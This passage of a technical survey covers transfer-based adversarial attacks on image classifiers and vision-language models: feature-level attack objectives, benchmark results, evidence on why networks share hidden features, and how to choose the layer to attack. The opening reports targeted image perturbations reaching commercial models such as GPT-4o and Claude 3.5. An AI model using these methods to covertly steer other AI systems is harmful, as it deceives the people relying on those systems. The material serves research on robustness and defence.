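The second and third rows use the same pictures, so the difference between them comes from matching earlier layers and patch averages. That difference is 27 points on LLaVA but less than 2 on UniDiffuser. Matching text features at intermediate layers adds almost nothing when the other terms are included, and on BLIP-2 the attack did slightly better without it (95.7%).

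These figures probably overstate transfer to an unfamiliar network. The paper lists layer settings for larger surrogates of the same types as the encoders in BLIP-2 and LLaVA, which suggests that the surrogate and the victim had similar or identical encoders. A stricter test used three CLIP encoders to attack commercial models with undisclosed designs, on 100 pictures. At 8/255, Wang and colleagues reached the target on GPT-4o 20% of the time, compared with 4% for M-Attack, an earlier method that randomly crops and resizes the picture. At 16/255, the rates were 79% and 47%. On Claude 3.5 they were 26% and 7%. The commercial models tested are now several generations old.

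The perturbations are also fragile. Saving the image as a JPEG before passing it to the victim model cut the success rate from 96.4% to 38.1% on LLaVA and from 94.7% to 27.4% on BLIP-2, although these rates were still higher than those of the competing attacks.

### Training a classifier on the hidden features

A single photograph is a poor description of a class, since much of what its features record is particular to that photograph. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, therefore learn the description from data. For a chosen layer and each class c, their Feature Distribution Attack trains a small network q_c that takes the hidden features and outputs the probability that the image belongs to c. Each q_c has two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learns from the ImageNet training set, while the surrogate's own weights stay fixed.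 The attack then raises the probability of the target class t:

maximise q_t(h(x′))

Two variants add a second term. One also lowers the probability of the correct class y:

maximise λ · q_t(h(x′)) − (1 − λ) · q_y(h(x′)), with λ = 0.8

The other rewards distance from the clean features:

maximise q_t(h(x′)) + η · ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖, with η = 0.000001

The table shows how often the victim made any error and how often it gave the chosen class, in per cent. The targets were random ImageNet classes, the budget was 16/255, and every attack took ten steps.

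| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, any error | Chosen class | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, any error | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 45.5 | 2.2 | 44.3 | 2.9 |
| Target probability only | 64.3 | 18.1 | 56.4 | 12.6 |
| Also lowering the correct class | 91.9 | 23.4 | 87.3 | 15.9 |
| Also rewarding distance | 81.7 | 30.9 | 82.6 | 24.3 |

Lowering the correct class's probability causes the most errors, but rewarding distance moves more images into the chosen class. An attack can therefore get better at causing errors without getting equally better at steering the victim towards the chosen class.

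Surprisingly, the distance term matters even with a weight of one in a million. This is probably because the small classifier soon assigns the target class a probability close to 1, so the gradient of its loss nearly vanishes. Since the attack rescales every gradient to the same size, even a tiny distance term can then determine the remaining steps. If so, the attack first finds a direction towards the target and then moves farther from the clean features, which resembles ILA's combination of direction and size.

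VGG-19 was a poor surrogate here too. In tests with ten classes, the best attack from VGG-19 made victims predict the target class only 2.3% of the time on average, compared with 34% from DenseNet-121 and 18% from ResNet-50. VGG-16 had been the best surrogate in FIA's untargeted experiments, so a surrogate that works well for untargeted attacks may not work well for targeted ones.

The method's main burden is preparation, because the attacker needs the training data and a separate classifier for every class and layer. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore ran most of their experiments on ten classes, and trained all 1,000 classifiers for only one layer of each of two surrogates.

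### Looking like the target at several depths

Features that resemble the target class at one layer may stop resembling it further on. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, extended the Feature Distribution Attack to several layers and added the surrogate's ordinary cross-entropy loss H for the target class. The full attack maximises

Σ_ℓ λ_ℓ · [ q_{ℓ,t}(h_ℓ(x′)) + η · ‖h_ℓ(x′) − h_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖h_ℓ(x)‖ ] − γ · H(f(x′), t)

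where ℓ runs over the chosen layers and the weights λ_ℓ are equal. A smaller convolutional design replaced the earlier classifiers. Each figure in the table is a targeted success rate from 75,000 attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, again at 16/255 and with ten steps.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| One hidden layer | 19.4 | 13.6 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
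| Five hidden layers | 38.6 | 31.0 | 29.7 | 15.1 |
| One hidden layer and the output | 40.3 | 24.9 | 42.3 | 13.2 |
| Five hidden layers and the output | 57.9 | 43.5 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

Adding the output loss to a single hidden layer helps about as much as adding four more hidden layers, and the two gains largely add up. The output loss was included because the one-layer attack did not reliably make even the surrogate predict the target. The classifier g therefore holds useful information for a targeted attack, although feature-level attacks were first developed to rely on it less. The two kinds of success again diverged on DenseNet-121, where the output loss doubled the one-layer attack's targeted success but made it cause fewer errors (84.4%, down from 90.3%).

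Inkawhich and colleagues chose the five layers by a search that measured transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 on separate images. This may slightly inflate the results in the first column, but they used the same layers against the other victims, where the gains are just as clear. They also tested victims whose training data and classes differed from the surrogate's, and reported up to ten times the targeted success of other transfer attacks.

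### Interfering with the features of a logit attack

The MI-FGSM baselines in these comparisons took only 10 or 20 steps. Zhao and colleagues later showed that targeted attacks need many more steps, and that simply maximising the target's logit then works well, according to *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023). Cross-entropy is almost zero once the surrogate gives the target a probability near 1, but the logit can keep rising.

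In *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran this logit attack for 300 steps at 16/255, with momentum, smoothed gradients and the random resizing of DI²-FGSM. From ResNet-50, it reached the target on DenseNet-121 74.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the five-layer attack. These figures don't compare the two objectives fairly, because the test images differ and the logit attack had thirty times as many steps. But they show that attacks on the output can be much stronger than the short baselines suggested. The logit attack still transferred badly to less similar networks such as Inception-v4, where it reached the target 9.4% of the time.

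Clean Feature Mixup (CFM), the method of Byun and colleagues, keeps the logit as its objective and disturbs the surrogate's hidden features while the attack runs. The attacker first passes a batch of clean images through the surrogate and stores their features. At every later step, each of many layers has some probability of replacing its features z with a mixture:

z′ = (1 − α) ⊙ z + α ⊙ z_clean

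Here z_clean comes from a randomly chosen clean image in the batch, and α holds a separate random number for each channel. CFM mixes features in the fully connected layers and the deeper convolutional ones. It skips the early layers because their features are so sensitive to small changes in the image that mixing them would disrupt the attack too much.

Byun and colleagues describe this as competition. If z_clean comes from the image under attack, the mixture weakens the perturbation's effect and moves the prediction back towards the correct class. If it comes from another image, the mixture acts like a competing attack that pushes the prediction towards that image's class. Optimising an actual competing attack would need extra backward passes, whereas CFM needs one extra forward pass at the start and a little arithmetic at each step.

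Suppose a later neuron supports the target class only when two channels add up to more than 6. One perturbation changes the channels from (0, 0) to (10, 0), and another changes them to (5, 5). Without mixing, both activate the neuron. If mixing halves the first channel, the sums become 5 and 7.5, and only the second perturbation still works. If mixing halves the second channel instead, both still work. An attacker who has to raise the logit under many such disturbances therefore tends to favour changes that rely on several features at once. A victim that barely responds to one of those features may still respond to the others.

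The example depends on the neuron's threshold. If everything after the mixed layer were linear, mixing would weaken all channels by the same share on average and would not change the average gradient's direction. The non-linear layers that follow must therefore create the pressure to use more features.

ILPD also gives the classifier a mixture of perturbed and clean features, but it mixes them at one layer, in a fixed proportion, and always takes the clean features from the image being attacked. CFM adds randomness, mixes features at many layers and also uses clean features from other images.

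### Learning the interference

CFM's disturbances are random, so many of them may do little to obstruct the attack. Feature Tuning Mixup (FTM), by Liang and colleagues, adds noise that learns to obstruct it:

minimise over x′ the maximum over n of L(f(x′; n), t)

L is the negative of the target's logit, and n is noise added to the features at the chosen layers. At each layer, the noise is 1% as long as the feature vector. Searching fully for the worst noise at every step would be slow, so FTM uses a single backward pass to get the gradients for both the image and the noise. It then updates the image to lower the loss and the noise to raise it. At each step, FTM updates the noise at only about a tenth of the layers and keeps the existing noise at the others. It also mixes in clean features, as CFM does.

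The next table gives average targeted success rates in per cent, excluding the surrogate, and the time per image with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The plain logit attack in this table uses stronger random resizing than the one above. The later rows add to it, except for ODI, which paints the image onto a random three-dimensional object and does not interfere with the features.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to nine convolutional networks | ResNet-50 to five transformers | Inception-v3 to nine convolutional networks | Seconds per image |
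|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attack | 44.0 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 1.23 |
| ODI | 66.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 | 4.38 |
| CFM | 72.0 | 21.8 | 32.9 | 1.39 |
| FTM | 75.1 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 1.54 |
| FTM, two copies | 77.4 | 29.8 | 46.2 | 2.92 |

CFM accounts for most of the improvement over the logit attack and takes 13% more computing time. The learned noise adds 3 to 5 points. In the last row, the attacker runs two copies of the surrogate with independent interference and attacks both. This helps most with Inception-v3. Two FTM copies also did better than five CFM copies.

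Interference helps the attack only up to a point. When Liang and colleagues mixed clean features into every eligible layer at once, the surrogate classified only 3.8% of clean images correctly, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. The perturbation has to overcome the interference, which it cannot do if the surrogate misclassifies nearly every image. With the learned noise alone, accuracy was 65.3% and the attack still worked, but its best results were worse than with mixing. Noise larger than about 4% of the features' magnitude also weakened the attack considerably.

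Liang and colleagues did not compare FTM with attacks that define their loss at a hidden layer, arguing that such losses are hard to use for targeted attacks. FIA and NAA rely on the true class, and ILA relies on another attack's output, but both obstacles seem avoidable. An attacker could compute feature importance in FIA and NAA for the target class's logit, and could give ILA the output of a targeted attack as its guide.

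According to the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, feature-space fine-tuning (FFT) takes a finished adversarial image and continues the attack at a middle layer, strengthening features that fit the target class and suppressing those of the original class.

### Targeted attacks in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark tested FFT and CFM alongside attacks on the logits, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. Logit Margin adjusts how the loss treats the gap between the top logits. Po+Trip replaces cross-entropy with another measure of distance between the logits and the target label, and adds a term that separates the target from the true class. For reference, Wang and colleagues also ran two untargeted attacks, BFA and ILPD, with a target. The last column shows the average across the seven ordinary victims and five defences, excluding the surrogate.

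| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of 12 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 99.1 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| Logit attack | 57.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Logit Margin | 56.5 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 11.0 |
| FFT | 97.3 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Po+Trip | 100.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| BFA | 24.8 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
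| ILPD | 14.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that manipulating intermediate representations "consistently outperforms" manipulating the logits, and they cite CFM, FFT and Po+Trip as the intermediate methods. Their results support this only for CFM, since neither FFT nor Po+Trip beats the plain logit attack on any of the 12 victims. Po+Trip should also be counted as a logit method, because they describe its loss as a function of the logits.

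When the surrogate is excluded, FFT's average success rate is little more than half the logit attack's. The averages printed in the benchmark are closer, at 13.3% for FFT and 14.8% for the logit attack, because they include the surrogate, which FFT fools far more often than the logit attack does.

CFM uses the target class's logit as its loss and disturbs the hidden features during optimisation, which is closer to data augmentation than to FIA or ILA. Its success shows that this disturbance helps a logit attack transfer, but it cannot show that a hidden-layer objective is better than a logit objective. The evidence for hidden-layer objectives in targeted attacks comes mainly from the two Feature Distribution Attack papers, and the benchmark's table of objectives does not include that attack.

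The logit attack may also have been at a disadvantage. It reached the target on its own surrogate only 57.2% of the time, whereas the version with random resizing in Liang and colleagues' tests did so 98.9% of the time with the same number of steps. BFA and ILPD have a similar but more severe problem. BFA's targeted attacks failed on the surrogate three times out of four, so its low scores are weak evidence about whether its features transfer. ILPD's decay may leave too little of the perturbation to move the surrogate's prediction to a distant class.

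Varying the input image can succeed more often than CFM's interference. L2T, an attack that works through image transformations, averaged a 53.0% success rate on the same 12 victims, and another, Everywhere Attack, averaged 36.4%. Wang and colleagues caution against comparing attacks from different categories, because an attacker can combine them. CFM's best results elsewhere come from such combinations. These methods almost never steered the most strongly defended networks. CFM, L2T and Everywhere Attack each reached the chosen class 0.2% of the time on the adversarially trained victim.

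## Why different networks share hidden features

Every feature-level attack relies on the assumption that an image that disturbs the surrogate's hidden features will also disturb the victim's. Researchers have compared the hidden features of separately trained networks for more than a decade, mostly for reasons unrelated to attacks, and found that networks share features, especially in early layers. But nearly all of these comparisons use ordinary photographs, whereas an attack depends on how hidden features change when a photograph is altered slightly.

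### Reusing and joining layers

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested whether the features a network learns for one task also work for another. They randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. They then copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify the images in B.

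Copying one or two layers barely reduced accuracy. Copying three reduced it a little, and copying four to seven reduced it more. The copied features worked less well when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones.

As a control, the researchers copied layers from network B and retrained the rest on the same task, B. Accuracy still fell when they copied three to six layers, most clearly with four or five. They concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had adapted to each other in ways that newly trained upper layers could not relearn. This explains most of the drop in accuracy at layers three to five. At layers six and seven, most of the drop came from features that were too specific to A.

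The control complicates the idea that networks share a feature extractor h and differ in the classifier g. In the middle layers, where many feature-level attacks operate, h seems to work best with the g it was trained with. Also, the experiment measures whether features are useful for another task, not whether a second network would have learned the same ones.

Model stitching tests compatibility more directly by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small linear layer trained to translate between them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 study in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still performed well, though early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. One network's later layers can therefore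 use another's features after translation, at least on clean images.

### Matching single neurons

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNet-type networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights. They paired each channel in one network with the channel in the same layer of another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from near 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst, so some features recurred and others appeared in only one of the two networks. On average, the matches were closest in the first convolutional layer and weakest in the fourth.

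A channel may have no match in another network even when both networks represent the same thing. One network might describe a range of faces with six channels and another might describe the same range with five, leaving one channel unpaired. Li, Yosinski and colleagues found that networks share such groups of features more reliably than the individual channels within them. Sharing a group could be enough for a transfer attack, because the attack needs only some combination of the victim network's channels to respond to the same change in the image.

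*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to eight vision models, including ResNets, vision transformers and image generators, some trained without class labels. It kept only pairs of neurons that were among each other's five closest matches, and typically found about 50 shared concepts, such as contours, object parts and colours.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted matched neurons in vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has only three to five times as many matches, so its matched share is between a third and a half of the smaller model's. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no such trend, so the matches come from training.

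Attacks such as FIA and NAA weight neurons one by one. In a larger surrogate, a greater share of those neurons has no close counterpart in other networks, which could affect how well the attacks transfer unless the weights favour neurons that do have one. Nobody seems to have checked whether the weights favour those neurons.

### Comparing whole layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers without pairing their neurons. Run the same n images through both networks and record the activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per image and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

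CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between each neuron in one layer and each neuron in the other. The denominator scales the result so that it lies between 0 and 1. Rotating the features, reordering the neurons or multiplying all the activations by a constant has no effect on the score.

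In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they used CKA to find the most similar layer in another. The most similar layer was the corresponding one 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a linear regression method and at most 15.1% for several older correlation measures. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar features in their early layers but not in their later ones, which agrees with the layer-copying experiment.

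A high CKA score can hide large differences between networks, because features that vary a lot dominate the score. Suppose two networks each have two features. On four images, the first feature takes the values (10, 10, −10, −10) in both networks, while the second takes the values (1, −1, 1, −1) in one network and (1, −1, −1, 1) in the other. The second feature is uncorrelated between the networks, but CKA is still 160,000/160,016, or about 0.9999. An attack that works through the second feature might fail to transfer despite this score.

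Real networks show a milder version of this. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks share mainly the directions in feature space with the most variance, and that a layer has far fewer of these directions than neurons. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 neurons, the shared part has about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes. These measurements make it more plausible that high-variance channels hold information other networks share, as Huang and colleagues inferred from their single-channel attacks.

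In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare ResNets with vision transformers. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled about the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The transformer's remaining layers were less similar to any ResNet layer. Attention accounts for some of the difference in the early layers. In the transformer's first block, the parts that drew on nearby patches produced the most ResNet-like features, and the parts that drew on more distant patches produced less similar ones.

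### Do better networks become more alike?

Huh and colleagues propose that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and data. For each pair of models, they found every photograph's nearest neighbours in both feature spaces and counted how many neighbours matched. Models that performed well on more tasks agreed with each other more than weaker models did. If this trend holds for the features that attacks disturb, attacks should transfer more easily as surrogate and victim models improve.

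The hypothesis also covers pairs of vision and language models, and most of the dispute concerns these pairs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores can rise with model size even when two sets of features are unrelated. CKA between random features grows with their dimension if the number of images stays fixed. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers also favours deeper models, because they have more pairs to search.

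To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing between images and captions and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced. Across 204 pairs of models, this reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As the language models improved, the paired models became more similar in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them.

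*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that these measures differ both in scale and in what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction can itself remove a trend when applied to the best of many layer pairs. When they compared models at mid depth or at the last layer, the corrected CKA scores still trended in the original direction as language-model size increased. They consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

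The evidence for shared features is weakest for very small changes to an image, which attacks depend on. Networks' agreement on a fixed number of nearest neighbours falls sharply as the set of test images grows. According to Shi and colleagues, this is at least partly because the nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer together, so the test compares the models over shorter distances. Distances between different photographs are also weak evidence of how two networks process one photograph and a copy altered by at most 16/255 per pixel.

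### Shared fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks share weaknesses as well as features because photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the class but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Networks trained for accuracy learn to use these patterns, and networks trained on similar data learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses a shared pattern then misleads all the networks that use it.

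In one experiment, researchers perturbed training images until a network assigned them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class. A person would consider almost every new label wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified ordinary test photographs far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that occur in real photographs and help to classify them. Because the researchers controlled both the perturbations and the labels, this is strong causal evidence that a second network can learn from patterns that fool the first. It doesn't show that feature-level attacks work mainly through those patterns, or that the patterns explain all transfer.

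This explanation is hard to reconcile with FIA's assumption that networks share features of the object and differ in their other features. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, networks also share patterns that no person would associate with the object, and an attack that avoids those patterns leaves out part of what makes perturbations transfer.

Perturbations can also transfer to classifiers that share no learned layers with the surrogate. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, trained simple classifiers on histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed summary of the directions of edges in an image. Perturbations made on VGG-16 with a budget of 4/255 or 8/255 lowered these classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value. FGSM lowered every classical classifier's accuracy more than an iterative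 attack did, as one would expect if extra steps overfit the surrogate.

These figures may exaggerate the effect. Hsain and colleagues appear to have tested the classifiers on altered copies of their own training images, where accuracy before alteration is unusually high. They also did not test random noise of the same size, which might have lowered accuracy considerably too. Still, the result suggests that a perturbation can transfer partly by damaging edges that almost any vision system would use.

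### Adversarially trained surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* found that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transfer to ordinary networks better than perturbations made on ordinary networks do. Adversarially trained networks learn from perturbed images, so they should rely less on fragile patterns. The finding therefore suggests that these patterns are not the only weakness networks share.

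The researchers adversarially trained 36 architectures with perturbations of up to 2/255. For the main transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims. Each had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They made adversarial images from 2,000 ImageNet photographs with perturbations of up to 16/255, using MIG, which combines momentum with integrated gradients on the pixels. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of each group of eight victims, calculated from the results for individual pairs. Lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

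| Surrogate architecture | Ordinary surrogate, ordinary victims | Adv. trained surrogate, ordinary victims | Ordinary surrogate, adv. trained victims | Adv. trained surrogate, adv. trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 28.5 | 23.6 | 49.0 | 11.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 45.1 | 8.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 40.0 | 28.2 | 49.1 | 11.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | 40.2 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 21.7 |
| Average | 32.9 | 26.6 | 48.1 | 13.2 |

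Adversarial training improved all four surrogates against both groups of victims. Against ordinary victims, the average gain was only 6.3 points, and the choice of architecture often mattered more. The ordinary EfficientNet-B0 was a better surrogate than the adversarially trained versions of the other three architectures.

The gain against adversarially trained victims was much larger, at 35 points. *Defense That Attacks* describes transfer between two adversarially trained networks as the strongest case, but those victims also had a lower clean accuracy to begin with (64.3%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary victims). Adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by almost the same amount in the two groups (51.2 and 51.7 points). Ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained victims by only 16.2 points, which explains most of the difference in gain between the groups.

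Some closely related pairs showed the opposite pattern. DenseNet-201 kept 8.5% accuracy on images from an ordinary DenseNet-121 and 12.0% on images from the adversarially trained version. For EfficientNet-B0 and the larger EfficientNet-B7, the figures were 14.4% and 22.9%. This fits the idea of shared fragile features if networks with similar designs tend to learn the same features. In that case, an attacker who knows the victim's architecture may do better with an ordinary surrogate.

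*Defense That Attacks* proposes that adversarially trained networks rely on parts of the object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, which other networks use too. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive because it consists of attribution maps for a few networks. The comparison of surrogates is stronger, since it includes an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each architecture, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The researchers used ready-made ordinary networks and trained the others themselves with different settings. They could have separated the effect of adversarial training from that of the settings by training the same networks on clean images with the same settings.

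These results don't rule out Ilyas and colleagues' account. The attack's perturbation budget was eight times the training budget, enough to damage features that withstand smaller perturbations. Ordinary networks may share both fragile patterns and sturdier object features, and adversarially trained surrogates may steer the attack towards the object features. MIG has no hidden-layer objective, so it's unclear whether feature-level attacks would gain as much.

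### Changing activations instead of pixels

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input, from representation-space attacks, which directly perturb a network's activations. They argue that representation-space attacks transfer only if the two networks' features are geometrically aligned, which seems to cast doubt on whether feature-level attacks can transfer.

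The proof uses two networks that compute the same function with different hidden features. The first has hidden features φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x). The second has hidden features Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. Q cancels out, so the networks give the same output for every image, and any change to the pixels changes both outputs by the same amount.

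If the attacker instead adds the same vector δ to the hidden features of each network, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. These changes are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ. For example, if w = (1, 0) and Q is a rotation by 90 degrees, adding δ = (1, 0) raises the first output by 1 but doesn't change the second, because Qδ = (0, 1).

If the two networks' H features are related by a random rotation, the δ that most harms the first network also affects the second, but the average size of that effect is about √(2/(πH)) times the size of its effect on the first. With 512 features, this is 3.5%, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

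Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. They optimised a single perturbation to make networks assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on networks that weren't used to optimise them. Activation perturbations fooled the networks they were optimised on but rarely fooled others, although those at the first layer had some success.

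Activation changes transferred between language models fine-tuned from the same starting model. The average cosine similarity between these models' features was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned models, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. Since CKA ignores rotations, an attacker can't use it to determine whether one model's activation change would have the same effect in another.

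None of this refutes FIA, ILA or the other feature-level attacks, because they change only the pixels and add nothing directly to the victim's activations. They use the surrogate's hidden features to choose that change, and the victim computes its own features from the altered image. In Gupta and colleagues' terms, they are data-space attacks.

The same two networks show why this matters. If an altered image moves the first network's features by Δ, it moves the second's by Q⁻¹Δ, and the second output changes by

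(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹Δ) = w · Δ

This is exactly the change in the first output. With the 90-degree rotation and Δ = (1, 0), the second network's features move by (0, −1). Its output weights are also (0, −1), so its output rises by 1. The rotation that made the activation attack fail has no effect on the pixel attack. However, the proof doesn't show that feature-level attacks transfer in practice, because real networks don't compute identical functions. Gupta and colleagues note that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

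### Similar features can respond differently

Two networks can have the same features on every photograph and still respond in opposite ways to a perturbation. Suppose an image is a single number, and all real photographs are whole numbers. One network's feature is h_A(x) = x, and the other's is

h_B(x) = x − sin(2πx)/π

The sine is zero at every whole number, so the features agree on all photographs, CKA is 1 and the nearest neighbours are the same. But at those points the slope of h_A is 1 and the slope of h_B is −1, so a slight increase in x raises the feature in one network and lowers it in the other.

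Real networks probably don't disagree this neatly, but if they did, similarity scores based on clean photographs would not detect it. Liu and colleagues found a related effect in whole networks, where the gradients of different accurate classifiers were nearly perpendicular.

The evidence that shared hidden features cause feature-level attacks to transfer is therefore still correlational. There is more direct evidence for the classifier g, because transfer improved when Li, Guo and colleagues replaced the surrogate's output gradient with the victim's. None of the studies described here includes an equivalent experiment for the extractor h, which would change how similar two networks' features are and measure the effect on an attack.

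Researchers could start with Nakka and Alahi's single-channel generators for VGG-16. If channels with close matches in DenseNet-121 produced perturbations that fooled DenseNet-121 more often, matched features would at least predict transfer. To test causation, researchers could train victims with the same architecture and accuracy but make their hidden features more or less similar to the surrogate's. They would then attack all the victims with the same images, using both a feature-level attack and MI-FGSM. If greater similarity helped the feature-level attack more than MI-FGSM, that would be direct evidence for the premise. If it helped both equally, shared features might explain transfer in general but not why attacking a hidden layer works better.

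## Which layer to attack

Researchers choose which layer to attack by trial, because no one can yet calculate from two networks' hidden features where an attack will transfer best. They run the same attack at many depths of the surrogate and compare its success rates on other networks. Success usually rises with depth, peaks somewhere in the middle and falls near the output, but the depth of the peak varies widely between experiments.

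### Where the peak falls

Inkawhich and colleagues ran the Activation Attack at 15 depths of VGG-19 and 23 depths of DenseNet-121, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Attacks on the middle layers of VGG-19 transferred best. For DenseNet-121, the best layer was instead the last one before the logits. But for a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, the early and middle layers did better than the late ones.

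Zhang and colleagues tried NAA at shallow, middle and deep layers of Inception-v3. Attacks on the deep layers fooled Inception-v3 itself most often, but attacks on the middle layers transferred better. Wang and colleagues also found that middle layers transferred better with FIA on Inception-v3 and VGG-16. Gao and colleagues found that middle layers worked best for Inception-v3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, while deeper layers worked better for DenseNet-121.

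The next table lists the best layer in each sweep or, for FIA and NAA, the layer the researchers chose. Relative depth is the share of convolutional layers on the longest path through the network that come at or before the listed layer.

| Attack | Surrogate | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILA | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | End of the third of four stages | 76% |
| ILA | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | After the third of four dense blocks | 73% |
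| ILA | GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | After the second of nine Inception modules | 25% |
| ILA | Inception-v3, ImageNet | Last convolution before the Inception modules | 11% |
| FIA and NAA | Inception-v3, ImageNet | First Inception module | 17% |
| FIA and NAA | ResNet-152, ImageNet | End of the second of four stages | 23% |
| FIA | VGG-16, ImageNet | Seventh of 13 convolutions (conv3.3) | 54% |
| Activation Attack | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Ninth of 16 convolutions | 56% |
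| Activation Attack | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | End of the fourth dense block | 100% |
| Activation Attack | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | End of the second dense block | 32% |
| Feature Distribution Attack | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | End of the third dense block | 73% |
| Feature Distribution Attack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Fifth of six blocks in the third stage | 76% |
| Feature Distribution Attack | VGG-19, ImageNet | Fourteenth of 16 convolutions | 88% |

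(The 32% assumes that the Activation Attack paper numbers DenseNet-121's layers in the same way for both datasets.)

"Middle" is evidently a loose term. FIA and NAA attack Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 in the first quarter of the network, while the Feature Distribution Attack works best about three quarters of the way through or later. Even within DenseNet-121, the best layer is variously at 32%, 73% and 100% of the depth, so the architecture alone does not determine it.

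The best layer to attack can change with the training data. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on 15 broad classes assembled from ImageNet's 1,000. The best single layer moved from the twelfth of the network's 16 blocks to the fourteenth. The Activation Attack's best layer in DenseNet-121 was also deeper with CIFAR-10's ten classes than with ImageNet's. The best layer may therefore be deeper when there are fewer classes, but two comparisons are weak evidence.

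The choice of layer also depends on the attacker's goal. Inkawhich and colleagues found that attacking early layers with the Feature Distribution Attack caused many errors but seldom produced the target class. They used the surrogate's small classifiers to track the target class's probability through each network. Images made at an early layer raised this probability most in the early layers and less in later ones, while images made at the best layers raised it throughout.

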